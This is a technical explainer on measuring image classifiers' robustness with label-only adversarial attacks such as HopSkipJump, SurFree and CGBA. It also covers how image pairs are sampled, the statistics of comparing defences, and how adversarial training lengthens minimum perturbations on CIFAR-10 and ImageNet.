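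## How can one search that sees only labels be run on every classifier?

A label-only attack sends images to the classifier and uses only the predicted labels, so it can run unchanged on an adversarially trained network, a corruption-trained network and the majority vote of a smoothed classifier. The distance it finds for each image is an upper limit on the minimum distance, as it is for a gradient attack.

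### Attacks without gradients

A defence can make gradients useless without moving the decision boundary. Defensive distillation, for example, trains a second network to reproduce the output probabilities of a first, and some gradient attacks then find almost nothing to follow. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, tested whether such defences also stop a search that reads only labels. They attacked three defended classifiers of MNIST digits and counted the images on which the attack succeeded within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3:

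- **Defensive distillation:** 86% of images after 1,000 queries and 99% after 50,000.
- **Region-based classification**, which takes a majority vote over random points around the image: 82% after 2,000 queries. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries the attack did about as well as a gradient attack built for this kind of defence.
- **Adversarial training:** 11.0% after 50,000 queries, compared with 7.4% for a standard gradient attack.

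Distillation had hidden the network's gradients but left its decision boundary close to the images, and the label-only search found it. The adversarially trained network resisted both kinds of attack. Chen and colleagues conclude that masked gradients, randomness and non-differentiable parts do not prevent their method from working.

A label-only search needs many queries because each one reveals only which side of the boundary the image is on. *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) reports that the first label-only attack, a random walk along the boundary, needed around a million queries for one ImageNet image. Later attacks reduced this to tens of thousands or fewer by using the boundary's geometry.

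### HopSkipJump

The search starts from an image pair. The source image is the one whose prediction the attack tries to change, and the target image belongs to another class. HopSkipJump then works in rounds:

1. **Bisect.** The classifier labels the midpoint of the line between the two images. If the midpoint is on the target's side of the boundary, it replaces the target end of the line, and otherwise it replaces the source end. Ten such queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length.
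2. **Estimate the normal.** The normal is the direction at right angles to the boundary. The attack adds many tiny random perturbations to the boundary point and reads the label of each result.
3. **Move.** It steps from the boundary point along the estimated normal, further into the target's side. In round t, the step is the current distance to the source divided by √t. If the step lands outside the target's side, the attack halves it and tries again.
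4. **Repeat.** It bisects the line from the new point to the source, which gives a new boundary point.

The estimate in step 2 is an average over random directions u of length 1:

normal ≈ average of φ(x + δu) · u

Here x is the boundary point, δ is a small number, and φ is +1 if the perturbed point is on the target's side and −1 otherwise. The sideways parts of the random directions cancel out, while the parts along the normal add up. Chen and colleagues use 100 directions in the first round and 100√t in round t, so this step uses most of the queries.

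A two-dimensional example shows why stepping away from the source helps. Suppose the source is at (0, 0), the target is 10 away at (6, 8), and the boundary is the vertical line x = 3. Bisection reaches the boundary at (3, 4), a distance of 5 from the source. A step of length 5 along the normal, (1, 0), then leads to (8, 4). The line from there back to the source crosses the boundary at (3, 1.5), only 3.35 from the source. With exact normals, the next two rounds give distances of 3.11 and 3.05, approaching the true minimum of 3.

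Chen and colleagues proved that, with exact gradients and a smooth boundary, the ℓ2 search converges to a point where the line from the source meets the boundary at a right angle. The nearest boundary point has this property, but other boundary points can too.

### The semicircular path

HopSkipJump's image doesn't get any closer to the source while the attack is estimating a normal, so a plot of distance against queries falls in steps separated by long flat stretches. Maho and colleagues designed SurFree to avoid this estimation. From the current boundary point, SurFree picks a random direction perpendicular to the line back to the source. It then searches in the plane defined by this direction and the line, along a circle whose diameter runs from the source to the boundary point.

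The search uses a circle because lines drawn from any point on a circle to the two ends of a diameter meet at a right angle. If the boundary is flat, it appears in the plane as a straight line. A perpendicular from the source meets this line at the point nearest the source, so the lines from that point to the source and to the current boundary point also form a right angle. The nearest point must therefore lie on the circle. A straight line crosses a circle at most twice, and one crossing is the current boundary point, so the other is the nearest point.

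In the example, the circle has centre (1.5, 2) and radius 2.5. It crosses x = 3 at (3, 4), where the search already is, and at (3, 0), which is 3 from the source. A point on the circle at an angle θ from the starting direction is 5 × cos θ from the source, so every point on the path is closer to the source than the starting point is. At 30° the path is at (3.98, 1.70), still on the target's side. At 60° it is at (2.48, −0.30), on the source's side. Bisecting the range between these angles leads to 53.1°, where the distance is 3. Going the other way round the circle, the search enters the source's side at once, so SurFree tries both directions.

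The plane in the example contains the nearest point, but a random plane in the space of ImageNet images almost never does. Searching a semicircle finds only the best point in its plane, so SurFree then tries another direction. Maho and colleagues prove that on a flat boundary this process reaches the nearest point after trying a complete set of perpendicular directions, which for ImageNet means more than 150,000.

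*CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) estimates the normal to the boundary much as HopSkipJump does, then searches along a semicircle as SurFree does, but in the plane that contains the normal and the line to the source. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) identifies this choice of plane as the difference between CGBA and SurFree. If the boundary is flat and the estimated normal is exact, searching one semicircle finds the boundary point nearest the source.

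The semicircle also tolerates some error in the normal. In the example, if the normal were 20° off, a straight search along it from the source would meet the boundary at a distance of 3.19. The semicircle would still end at 3, because the wrong normal lies in the same plane. In an image space, an error usually tilts the plane too, so CGBA needs repeated rounds.

### What has to stay the same

To compare classifiers with "one attack geometry", an evaluator has to fix more than the name of the attack:

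- **Norm.** The semicircle relies on right angles and lengths in ℓ2. HopSkipJump has an ℓ∞ version, which uses only the signs of the estimated normal. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, describe other ℓ∞ attacks that change every value by the same amount and search only for the best pattern of increases and decreases.
- **Success rule.** An untargeted attack accepts any label other than the source's, which matches the definition of the minimum distance. A targeted attack accepts only the target image's label. Its result is still an upper limit on the minimum distance, but often a much looser one.
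- **Starting images.** Every classifier should face the same pairs. Both Chen and colleagues and Maho and colleagues give competing attacks the same starting point for this reason.
- **Path rule and settings.** SurFree's mean distance on ImageNet after 1,000 queries was 17.2 when it drew random directions pixel by pixel. It was 10.2 with the default setting, which draws smoother patterns and adapts them to the image.
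- **Query budget.** The count should include the queries for bisection and for estimating normals. For a smoothed classifier, one complete vote counts as one query.
- **Image resolution.** ℓ2 distances at 224 × 224 pixels are not comparable with those at 32 × 32.
- **Pixel scaling.** Distances on a scale of 0 to 255 are 255 times those on a scale of 0 to 1. Many networks also rescale their inputs internally, so the evaluator should measure the perturbation before that step.

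The success rule greatly affects the distance found on ImageNet. After 20,000 queries on the same network, Chen and colleagues found a median ℓ2 distance of 0.84 for untargeted attacks and 10.95 for targeted ones. On a CIFAR-10 network, the corresponding distances were 0.13 and 0.21.

### Curved boundaries

The semicircle's guarantee fails when the boundary is curved, and whether the semicircle or HopSkipJump's path is better depends on the boundary's shape. Suppose the source and target are the same as in the example, but the target's class occupies only a disc of radius 5 centred on (8, 4). Bisection still arrives at (3, 4), and the normal there still points along (1, 0). The nearest point of the disc is 3.94 from the source, but the semicircle leaves the disc at about (3.86, 1.19), which is 4.04 away. HopSkipJump does better here because its first step happens to land on the centre of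 the disc, so the line back to the source passes through the nearest point.

Reza and colleagues plotted the boundary of an ImageNet network for a few examples. It was nearly flat in untargeted attacks but strongly curved around a narrow region in targeted ones, so they built a variant, CGBA-H, for targeted attacks. CGBA-H starts in the direction of the estimated normal and repeatedly halves the angle back towards the current boundary point until it finds the target's label again. It then runs a binary search along the straight line towards the source. After 5,000 queries on ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet network, the median targeted distance was 21.8 with CGBA-H and 41.7 with CGBA. In untargeted attacks CGBA did slightly better, at 1.44 against 1.51.

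Label-only searches, like gradient searches, can get stuck far from the nearest point on the decision boundary. Chen and colleagues warn of this for targeted searches that start from an arbitrary image. The line between the starting image and the original may also cross the boundary several times, and bisection finds only one of the crossings.

The overshoot can differ from one classifier to another, as it does with gradient attacks. Reza and colleagues suggest that adversarial training flattens the boundary, which would help CGBA. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, ran several attacks on an ordinary vision transformer (ViT) and on an adversarially trained one. Their own attack, LGC, runs the semicircular search inside the compressed image representation of a separate network. These are the median ℓ2 distances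 after 10,000 queries:

| Attack | Untargeted, ordinary | Untargeted, adversarially trained | Targeted, ordinary | Targeted, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 3.75 | 8.71 | 9.4 | 36.1 |
| CGBA | 1.40 | 1.34 | 8.3 | 20.5 |
| CGBA-H | 1.48 | 1.58 | 8.5 | 13.0 |
| LGC | 2.88 | 1.66 | 5.6 | 11.2 |

In the untargeted test, adversarial training appears to more than double the distance when measured with HopSkipJump, but CGBA finds almost no difference, and LGC finds the adversarially trained network easier to fool. HopSkipJump's median is 2.7 times CGBA's on the ordinary network and 6.5 times on the adversarially trained one, so its overshoot differs between the two networks.

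The smallest figure in each column is the best estimate. For untargeted attacks, the smallest medians are 1.40 and 1.34, too close to suggest that adversarial training changed the median. The averages do differ, with the best attack on each network giving 1.7 for the ordinary network and 2.8 for the adversarially trained one. In targeted attacks, all four methods find larger distances on the adversarially trained network, by factors of 1.5 to 3.9. The two networks were tested on different samples of images, so none of these comparisons is exact.

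### Noisy answers

Bisection assumes that the classifier always gives the same answer for the same image. A classifier that votes over random noise may not do so near its boundary, where the vote is close to a tie. A single wrong answer sends the bisection into the wrong half of the line, and later steps cannot correct the error. Chen and colleagues saw their search become unstable on region-based classification for this reason, so they made the bisection coarser.

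Noise can also produce distances that are too small. If the vote by chance returns a different label at a point where it would normally return the original one, the attack records a false success, and the distance it found is no longer a safe upper limit. An evaluator can guard against this by repeating the vote on the final image with fresh noise and many more samples.

### Unfinished searches

Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, ran five targeted attacks on the same ResNet-50 with the same 1,000 image pairs. Two of the attacks are new here. AHA uses the average of its earlier queries to guide random steps. TEA, their own method, keeps the edges in the target image and blends the smoother areas towards the source, then hands over to CGBA-H after about 600 queries. The median ℓ2 distances were:

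| Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 92.8 | 86.8 | 83.3 | 79.6 |
| CGBA | 88.9 | 80.7 | 48.7 | 6.6 |
| CGBA-H | 83.1 | 58.8 | 22.8 | 4.2 |
| AHA | 80.4 | 52.1 | 18.4 | 6.4 |
| TEA, then CGBA-H | 73.2 | 41.1 | 18.3 | 4.0 |

After 100 queries, the medians range from 73.2 to 92.8 for the same network and image pairs. The last column shows that the true median for these pairs is at most 4.0, so every figure in the first column is at least 18 times the true median. At that stage, the distances mostly reflect how far apart the two images were and how quickly each attack reduces the distance at first. Liu and colleagues similarly point out that in untargeted attacks, random starting directions usually leave the search far from the boundary, and fewer than 100 queries can't improve them much.

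A small budget can also reverse a ranking of classifiers. Two groups ran CGBA-H on the same four types of ordinary ImageNet network, and both published medians for 1,000 and 20,000 queries:

| Network | Swaminathan and Akgün, 1,000 | Swaminathan and Akgün, 20,000 | Reza and colleagues, 1,000 | Reza and colleagues, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 58.8 | 4.19 | 56.0 | 4.03 |
| ResNet-101 | 55.8 | 4.51 | 55.7 | 4.52 |
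| VGG16 | 56.4 | 3.99 | 52.8 | 3.67 |
| ViT | 49.4 | 4.64 | 42.5 | 4.83 |

In both studies, ViT looks the least robust of the four after 1,000 queries and the most robust after 20,000. The attack gets close to ViT's boundary faster but ends up further from the source.

A targeted search on ImageNet can need more than 20,000 queries to converge. In Swaminathan and Akgün's test on ResNet-50, CGBA-H's median perturbation was still falling, from 5.9 at 15,000 queries to 4.2 at 20,000. Chen and colleagues report that HopSkipJump had not converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries. Their own targeted median after 20,000 queries was 10.95, more than ten times the average of 0.96 they cite for the targeted Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients.

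Published runs of the same attack also disagree. These are median targeted distances on an ordinary ResNet-50 after 10,000 queries:

| Attack | Reza and colleagues | Swaminathan and Akgün | Khine and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 17.7 | 81.6 | 18.2 |
| CGBA | 17.3 | 22.1 | 74.1 |
| CGBA-H | 9.5 | 10.2 | 50.9 |

Differences in code or settings are a more likely cause of these gaps than the choice of image pairs, which is unlikely to have such a large effect. In the first two studies, the CGBA-H figures nearly agree, but the HopSkipJump figures differ by a factor of more than four. In the first and third, the HopSkipJump figures agree, but the figures for the other two attacks do not. A comparison of defences should therefore use one implementation throughout rather than combine figures from several papers.

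The results are much more consistent on CIFAR-10. Reza and colleagues attacked one ordinary network for each dataset with all three path rules, untargeted, and found these median distances:

| Attack | ImageNet, 1,000 queries | ImageNet, 20,000 | CIFAR-10, 1,000 | CIFAR-10, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 13.42 | 1.79 | 0.531 | 0.140 |
| SurFree | 8.44 | 0.97 | 0.428 | 0.140 |
| CGBA | 6.03 | 0.59 | 0.409 | 0.135 |

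After 20,000 queries, the three medians on CIFAR-10 are within 4% of each other, while on ImageNet the largest is still three times the smallest. Agreement between searches that took different paths suggests that they have nearly finished, but it doesn't prove that they have found the minimum, because all of them could miss the same closer point. An evaluator can run the same check on each classifier in a comparison.

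## How are the image pairs chosen, and how does the choice affect the result?

The evaluator chooses the source and target images that a label-only search starts from. Even with the same search and classifiers, a different choice can change a classifier's average distance and sometimes the ranking of two classifiers.

### Sampling rules in use

Evaluators usually take source images from a dataset's test or validation set and discard those the classifier gets wrong. Swaminathan and Akgün drew 1,000 pairs from the ImageNet validation set, each containing images from two different classes. They required a correct prediction for both images but did not specify which of their four networks had to make it. Chen and colleagues spread their source images evenly over classes. They used 1,000 images for each of the smaller datasets and 100 for ImageNet, the latter drawn from ten randomly chosen classes.

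Spreading the image pairs evenly across classes matters because robustness varies by class. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) measured how often predictions survive random noise and found a network significantly more robust on frogs than on airplanes. A sample with too many frogs would overstate that network's robustness.

There are several rules for choosing the target:

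- **Uniform draw.** Chen and colleagues pick the target class at random from the wrong labels, then pick a random test image of that class. Every attack starts from the same image.
- **Next class.** Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, set the target label to (y + 1) mod C, where y is the true label's number and C is the number of classes. The last class wraps round to the first.
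- **All classes.** *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* attacks towards every wrong class and reports the easiest and the hardest, as well as a random one. For ImageNet it samples 100 target classes instead of trying all 999.
- **Least likely class.** Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, aim at the class that the network considers least likely. They also run attacks with random targets and untargeted attacks.

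The next-class rule is easy to reproduce but covers only 10 of the 90 possible combinations of source and target class in CIFAR-10. Because the dataset lists cat, deer, dog and frog in that order, a cat source always gets a deer target and a dog source always gets a frog, and cats are never paired with dogs. On ImageNet, the rule often pairs similar classes because they tend to have neighbouring numbers. More than a hundred dog breeds, for example, are numbered in one block. Ma and colleagues also use the same starting image whenever the target class is the same. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 sources, about 100 searches would start from each target image, so one unusual image could affect a tenth of the results.

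For untargeted attacks, Chen and colleagues use random noise instead of a target image, blending more of it into the source until the label changes. This makes it harder to compare defence families fairly. Most smoothed classifiers and some corruption-trained ones are trained on noise and so tolerate more of it, which means their searches would start further from the source. A fixed photograph is a better choice for this comparison because it gives every classifier the same starting point.

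The target needs to be a real picture. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023), whose attack pastes parts of a target image onto the source, found that single-colour targets almost never worked. Whether the photographs came from ImageNet or elsewhere made very little difference.

### The filtering problem

Evaluators usually compute a classifier's distances only on images it labels correctly. When comparing several classifiers, they can apply this filter to each one separately or keep only the images that all of them label correctly.

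Filtering the images separately for each classifier gives each one a different test set. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, define an attack's success rate as a share of the images that the attacked classifier labels correctly, so the denominator changes with the classifier. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020) started with the same list of images and target labels for every classifier but filtered it separately for each, so the number of images differed slightly between classifiers.

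The two rules can produce opposite rankings. Suppose classifiers A and B have these minimum distances on five images:

| Image | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.3 | misclassified |
| 5 | 0.2 | misclassified |
| Mean, filtered separately | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Median, filtered separately | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Mean, shared images only | 1.00 | 0.87 |
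| Median, shared images only | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Separate filtering ranks B first, although A has the larger distance on every image that both classify correctly. A's average is lower because it includes two difficult images that only A gets right. Such images are common. Mickisch and colleagues found that misclassified images tend to lie near the decision boundary, and an image that one classifier gets wrong often lies near another's boundary.

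Su and colleagues tried both rules on 18 ImageNet networks with accuracies from 41.5% to 82.7%, and found that more accurate networks had smaller distances. Separate filtering could produce this pattern by itself, because accurate networks keep more of the difficult images. But the results were consistent when the group used only the 327 of its 1,000 images that all 18 networks got right. None of these networks had a defence, so the filtering rule could still affect comparisons between classifiers from different defence families.

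A shared set, limited to images that every classifier gets right, can exclude much of the data. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, kept only the images that seven ImageNet networks all classified correctly, which left 19,025, or 38% of the validation set. The loss can be larger with smoothed classifiers. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier trained at σ = 1.0 gets only 44% of clean ImageNet images right, so a shared set that includes it can hold at most 44% of the images, however accurate the other classifiers are.

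The images that remain are also easier than average. Ozbulak and colleagues found that the closer a network's probabilities for its first and second choices were, the smaller the ℓ2 perturbation the image needed, with correlations between −0.54 and −0.64 for three attacks. Distances on a shared set will therefore tend to overstate the robustness of typical images. The set also depends on which classifiers are compared, so adding a third can reverse the ranking of the first two.

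Requiring both images of a pair to be classified correctly discards more of the data. If an evaluator drew random pairs and then filtered them, only about 11% would remain with Su and colleagues' 18 networks (0.327 × 0.327). It is better to filter the images before pairing them. An untargeted search doesn't need the classifiers to label the target image correctly, as long as they all give it a label other than the source image's.

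### Targeted and untargeted distances

The untargeted minimum distance is the smallest of the targeted ones:

d(x) = min over all classes t ≠ f(x) of d_t(x)

where d_t(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation that gives the image label t. A randomly chosen target is rarely the closest, and the gap should grow with the number of classes. Chen and colleagues' medians after 20,000 queries fit this. The targeted median was 1.3 times the untargeted one on MNIST and 1.6 times on CIFAR-10, both with ten classes. It was 4.8 times on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and images of the same size as CIFAR-10, and 13 times on ImageNet, where the targeted searches had not finished.

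Some classes are also closer together than others. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) changed a single pixel per image and succeeded unusually often between dogs and cats. For most pairs of classes, the number of successes was similar in both directions. Ozbulak and colleagues noticed that many of their perturbed images were classified into categories close in meaning to the original. Untargeted searches therefore often measure the distance to a similar class, while searches with random targets on ImageNet mostly measure the distance to dissimilar ones.

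Whether the attacks are targeted can change the apparent benefit of a defence. The best median distance for Khine and colleagues' adversarially trained vision transformer was larger than the ordinary network's only in targeted attacks. A comparison of minimum distances should use the untargeted result, because targeted distances measure how much an attacker must change an image to get one particular wrong label.

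### The reference-image experiment in GuidedRay

Even for a fixed target class, the choice of image affects the result. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how much an image of the target class helps an ℓ∞ search find that class. For each of three datasets, they took 5,000 correctly classified source images, gave each a random target class, and then chose a reference image from either the target class or another class.

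They kept only the sign of each value in the difference between the reference and the source, which gives a direction made up of +1s and −1s. Moving along this direction raises or lowers every value by the same amount, except where a value reaches the limit of 0 or 1. They checked 200 step sizes between 0 and 1 and counted a success if the network returned the target label at any of them.

| Dataset | Reference from another class | Reference from the target class |
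|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 10.1% |

Target-class references worked better on every dataset, most of all on ImageNet, where the advantage was about twentyfold. Even so, nine in ten of them failed there. Keeping only the signs of the difference between two images discards how much each value has to change, so the resulting path usually misses the target class. A search along the straight line between the images avoids this problem because the line ends at the target image.

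The experiment measures whether a direction ever reaches the target class, but gives little information about the distance needed. A step size of 1 turns every value into 0 or 1, which destroys most of the picture, yet reaching the target class this way still counts as a success. All three networks were undefended, so the percentages may differ between types of defence.

In a further test, Yuan and colleagues gave their full attack several references from the target class instead of one, with the same limit of 5,000 queries. On ImageNet, the share of attacks that succeeded within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.2 rose from 40.2% with one reference to 66.7% with five and 77.4% with thirty. On CIFAR-10, the share within a distance of 0.03 rose from 81.0% with one to 90.8% with five and 91.1% with ten. With a single target image, the result therefore depends heavily on which image is chosen, particularly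 on ImageNet.

### Raw distance and percentage reduction

Swaminathan and Akgün count an attack as successful when it reduces the distance between the two images by a chosen percentage. Their attack needed 251 queries on average for a 60% reduction, and the next fastest needed 845. This is a sensible measure of an attack's speed because pairs start at different distances.

It is a poor measure of a classifier's robustness. If a search ends 4 from the source, the reduction is 96% for a pair that started 100 apart and 90% for a pair that started 40 apart. The boundary point is equally close in both cases. Averaging percentages also gives more weight to pairs that start close together, which can reverse a ranking:

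| | Starting distance | Found distance, A | Found distance, B | Remaining, A | Remaining, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 100 | 10 | 7 | 10% | 7% |
| Pair 2 | 40 | 2 | 4 | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | | 6.0 | 5.5 | 7.5% | 8.5% |

A is more robust than B by raw distance but less robust by percentage. Only raw distance estimates the minimum distance, but the percentage helps identify searches that have barely moved from their target image.

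Classifiers that take images of different sizes need a different adjustment. Su and colleagues divide ℓ2 distances by the number of pixels. Chen and colleagues divide the distance by the square root of the number of values, which gives the typical change per value. The square root is the better choice because ℓ2 length grows with it.

### Medians, means and sampling error

Chen and colleagues report medians with quartiles, while Ma and colleagues report means. This choice can change the result. In the best untargeted attacks on Khine and colleagues' two vision transformers, the medians were nearly equal but the means were not. Mahmood and Rathbun object that a median alone doesn't show how often an attack succeeds or how large the average perturbation is. Reporting the median, the mean and the whole robustness–perturbation curve avoids this choice.

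These numbers also depend on which images the evaluator draws. Ozbulak and colleagues drew 1,000 of their 19,025 images at random and repeated this 10,000 times. Across the draws, the mean ℓ2 perturbation varied by up to 1.01 and the mean ℓ∞ perturbation by up to 0.03, which is about the maximum perturbation allowed on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard. They used transfer attacks, which build a perturbation on one network and try it on another, so these figures may not apply to label-only searches.

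The difference of 1.01 exaggerates the usual problem because it is between the highest and lowest means from 10,000 draws. If the means follow a bell curve, those extremes are about 7.7 standard errors apart, so one standard error is about 0.13. A typical sample of 1,000 images then gives a mean within about 0.26 of the true one. An error of that size can still reverse a close ranking if each classifier has its own random sample.

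Ozbulak and colleagues reduced the range from 1.01 to 0.71 by removing the images on which a network was most and least confident. This makes results more stable, but it also removes some of the least and most robust images, which a comparison of defences should include.

### Paired comparisons and the number of pairs

Using the same pairs for every classifier removes much of the sampling error from the comparison. Some images are close to the boundary for nearly every classifier, and this shared difficulty cancels when the evaluator subtracts one classifier's distance from the other's for each image. If both classifiers' distances have a standard deviation of 1.0 and their correlation is 0.8, the differences have a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.2), or about 0.63.

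The simplest paired test is the sign test, which counts how often each classifier has the larger distance. Suppose classifier A has the larger distance on 540 of 1,000 pairs and classifier B on the other 460. If each were equally likely to have the larger distance on any pair, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. The test doesn't measure how large the differences are, so an evaluator also needs a confidence interval for their size.

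A bootstrap provides one for almost any summary, including the median:

1. Draw 1,000 pairs from the original 1,000 with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Compute both classifiers' medians on this new sample and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If several pairs share a source image, the program should draw source images and keep all their pairs together. Otherwise it treats related results as independent and makes the interval too narrow. The same problem arises when many pairs share a target image, as they can under the next-class rule.

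The number of pairs needed depends on the mean difference Δ that the evaluator wants to detect and on the standard deviation s of the per-pair differences. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level,

n ≈ 7.84 × (s / Δ)²

| Difference to detect (Δ / s) | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 |
| 0.2 | 196 |
| 0.1 | 784 |
| 0.05 | 3,136 |

A sample of 100 pairs, the size of Chen and colleagues' ImageNet test, is enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.28 times s, and 1,000 pairs are enough for about 0.09 times s. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, detecting a difference of 0.1 takes 314 shared pairs, compared with 1,568 images for each classifier if the random samples are separate.

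Using more image pairs reduces only the error from sampling images. It does not correct the bias that arises when the search overestimates the smallest perturbation more for one classifier than for another. Even thousands of pairs can't show which family is more robust if only one network from each is tested, because networks within a family also differ.

### A sampling protocol for the three defence families

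The following procedure gives adversarially trained, smoothed and corruption-trained classifiers the same test:

1. **Choose the classifiers first.** Include several from each family, all with the same image resolution and pixel scale. Record every classifier's label for each candidate image.
2. **Settle the smoothed classifiers' labels.** Repeat each vote with fresh noise, and count the image as correct only if the votes agree on the right label. Report how many images this removes, because they are probably among the closest to the boundary.
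3. **Draw source images evenly across classes.** Use the images that all classifiers label correctly for the main comparison, and report how many are left. Then repeat the comparison for each two classifiers on all the images that both get right. If the ranking changes, it depends on the filter.
4. **Give each source five target images.** Draw them from five different wrong classes, and use only photographs to which no classifier gives the source's label. Every classifier gets the same five.
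5. **Run an untargeted search from each target.** Keep the smallest of the five distances, with the same query budget for every classifier. *PopSkipJump* (2021) describes a version of HopSkipJump for classifiers with random outputs, which adjusts its number of queries to the noise. It is almost as efficient as the original on nearly deterministic classifiers, so it could serve all three families.
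6. **Run a pilot on about 100 source images.** Use the spread of the paired differences to calculate how many sources the full test needs.
7. **Report raw distances.** Give the median, mean and curve for each classifier, with bootstrap intervals for the paired differences. Publish clean accuracy beside them, along with a second set of results in which misclassified images count as zero.
8. **Compare families across their members.** For a claim about a whole family, the bootstrap should resample the classifiers as well as the source images. With only two or three classifiers per family, the evaluator should show each one's result separately.

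## How much does ℓp adversarial training lengthen the smallest perturbation?

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can move the decision boundary seven or eight times farther from a typical image, measured in the norm used for training. Distances in other norms usually grow less, and some barely grow at all. The network also tends to lose several percentage points of clean accuracy.

### Distances in the training norm

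Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed before-and-after measurement in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They compared two ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, one ordinary and one adversarially trained against ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.5. They used 100 test images, ten per class, that both networks label correctly, so errors on unperturbed images don't affect the distances.

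For each image, their search looks for a short perturbation that changes the predicted label and leaves a valid image. It then looks for more such perturbations, up to 50 in total, each as short as possible and at right angles to all the earlier ones. The length of the first estimates the minimum distance to the decision boundary, and the lengths of the later ones show how quickly the distance to the boundary grows in other directions.

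Paiton and colleagues published accuracies at several perturbation lengths. Dividing these by clean accuracy gives a whole number of images in every case, so the results can be read as the number of images, out of 100, whose boundary lies beyond each length:

| ℓ2 length | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
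|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

In the first direction, the ordinary network's median is between 0.1 and 0.25, and the adversarially trained network's is between 0.5 and 1. The increase is therefore between twofold and tenfold. Straight-line interpolation puts the medians at about 0.11 and 0.84, a factor of about 7.5. (The paper's abstract speaks of distances that "reduce" after adversarial training, but its results show them growing.)

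The same group repeated the test on MNIST with 500 images. At a perturbation ℓ2 length of 2, the ordinary network's accuracy was 1.8% and the adversarially trained network's was 69.0%. They also trained these networks from five random seeds, and the distances varied less between seeds than between images.

An older study, *Not So Robust After All* (Garaev, Rasheed and Khan, 2023), found a similar increase with a weaker attack, DeepFool. On CIFAR-10, the mean ℓ2 distance was 0.17 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 1.37 for an ℓ2-trained one. For the smaller ResNet-18, the means were 0.18 and 0.66. But an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 had a mean of only 0.10, less than the ordinary network's, even though it resisted other attacks much better. Garaev and colleagues questioned the method's reliability because of this network's results.

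The evidence for ℓ∞ training is less direct. The small ordinary CIFAR-10 network in Risse and colleagues' comparison had a robust accuracy of 40% at 1/255, so its median ℓ∞ distance was below 1/255. Eleven of the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks tested by Scionis and colleagues had robust accuracies of 51% to 68% at 8/255, so their medians are above 8/255 if the attacks came close to the true minimum. The difference is then more than eightfold, but some of it may come from the networks' size and design.

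### The shape of the boundary

By the same interpolation, the median perturbation size along the tenth direction in the table is about 0.17 for the ordinary network and 1.5 for the adversarially trained one, less than twice the first-direction median in both cases. A defence that removed only the nearest crossing would therefore typically leave others only moderately farther away.

Paiton and colleagues also drew 100 random combinations of these directions for each image and used binary search to find the boundary along each combination. The distance grew smoothly as they combined more directions, and it varied less in the adversarially trained network.

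They then measured how sharply the boundary bends. The principal curvatures at a boundary point measure how much the boundary bends along a set of perpendicular directions, and they are all zero where it is flat. Computing them requires a smooth network, so the group used smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, which have a sharp corner. On 50 images, the adversarially trained network had a flatter boundary, both close to the images and between pairs of test images. The difference was larger in the directions that attacks find than in random ones.

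DeepFool and the semicircular search both work best on flat boundaries, so they should overstate the distance more on an ordinary network than on an adversarially trained one, and therefore understate the gain from training. But in Khine and colleagues' test, HopSkipJump overshot more on the adversarially trained transformer, so flatter boundaries don't help every search.

Adversarial training also changes which wrong classes lie nearby. Paiton and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly the wrong labels around an image are spread over the classes, with higher entropy meaning a more even spread. Adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes in ResNet-50, with the largest increase for deer, from 1.41 to 1.98, but for only six in a larger network. Where the spread becomes more even, fewer perturbations end in the most similar class, so the measured gain may differ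 between a targeted attack towards one fixed class and an untargeted attack.

At these distances, some perturbations start to change what a person sees. One image of a ship could pass for a car at first glance after a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.12, while an image of a horse still clearly showed a horse after one of length 1.2. A classifier that kept the label "ship" as the perturbation grew would eventually be wrong.

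### Training method and architecture

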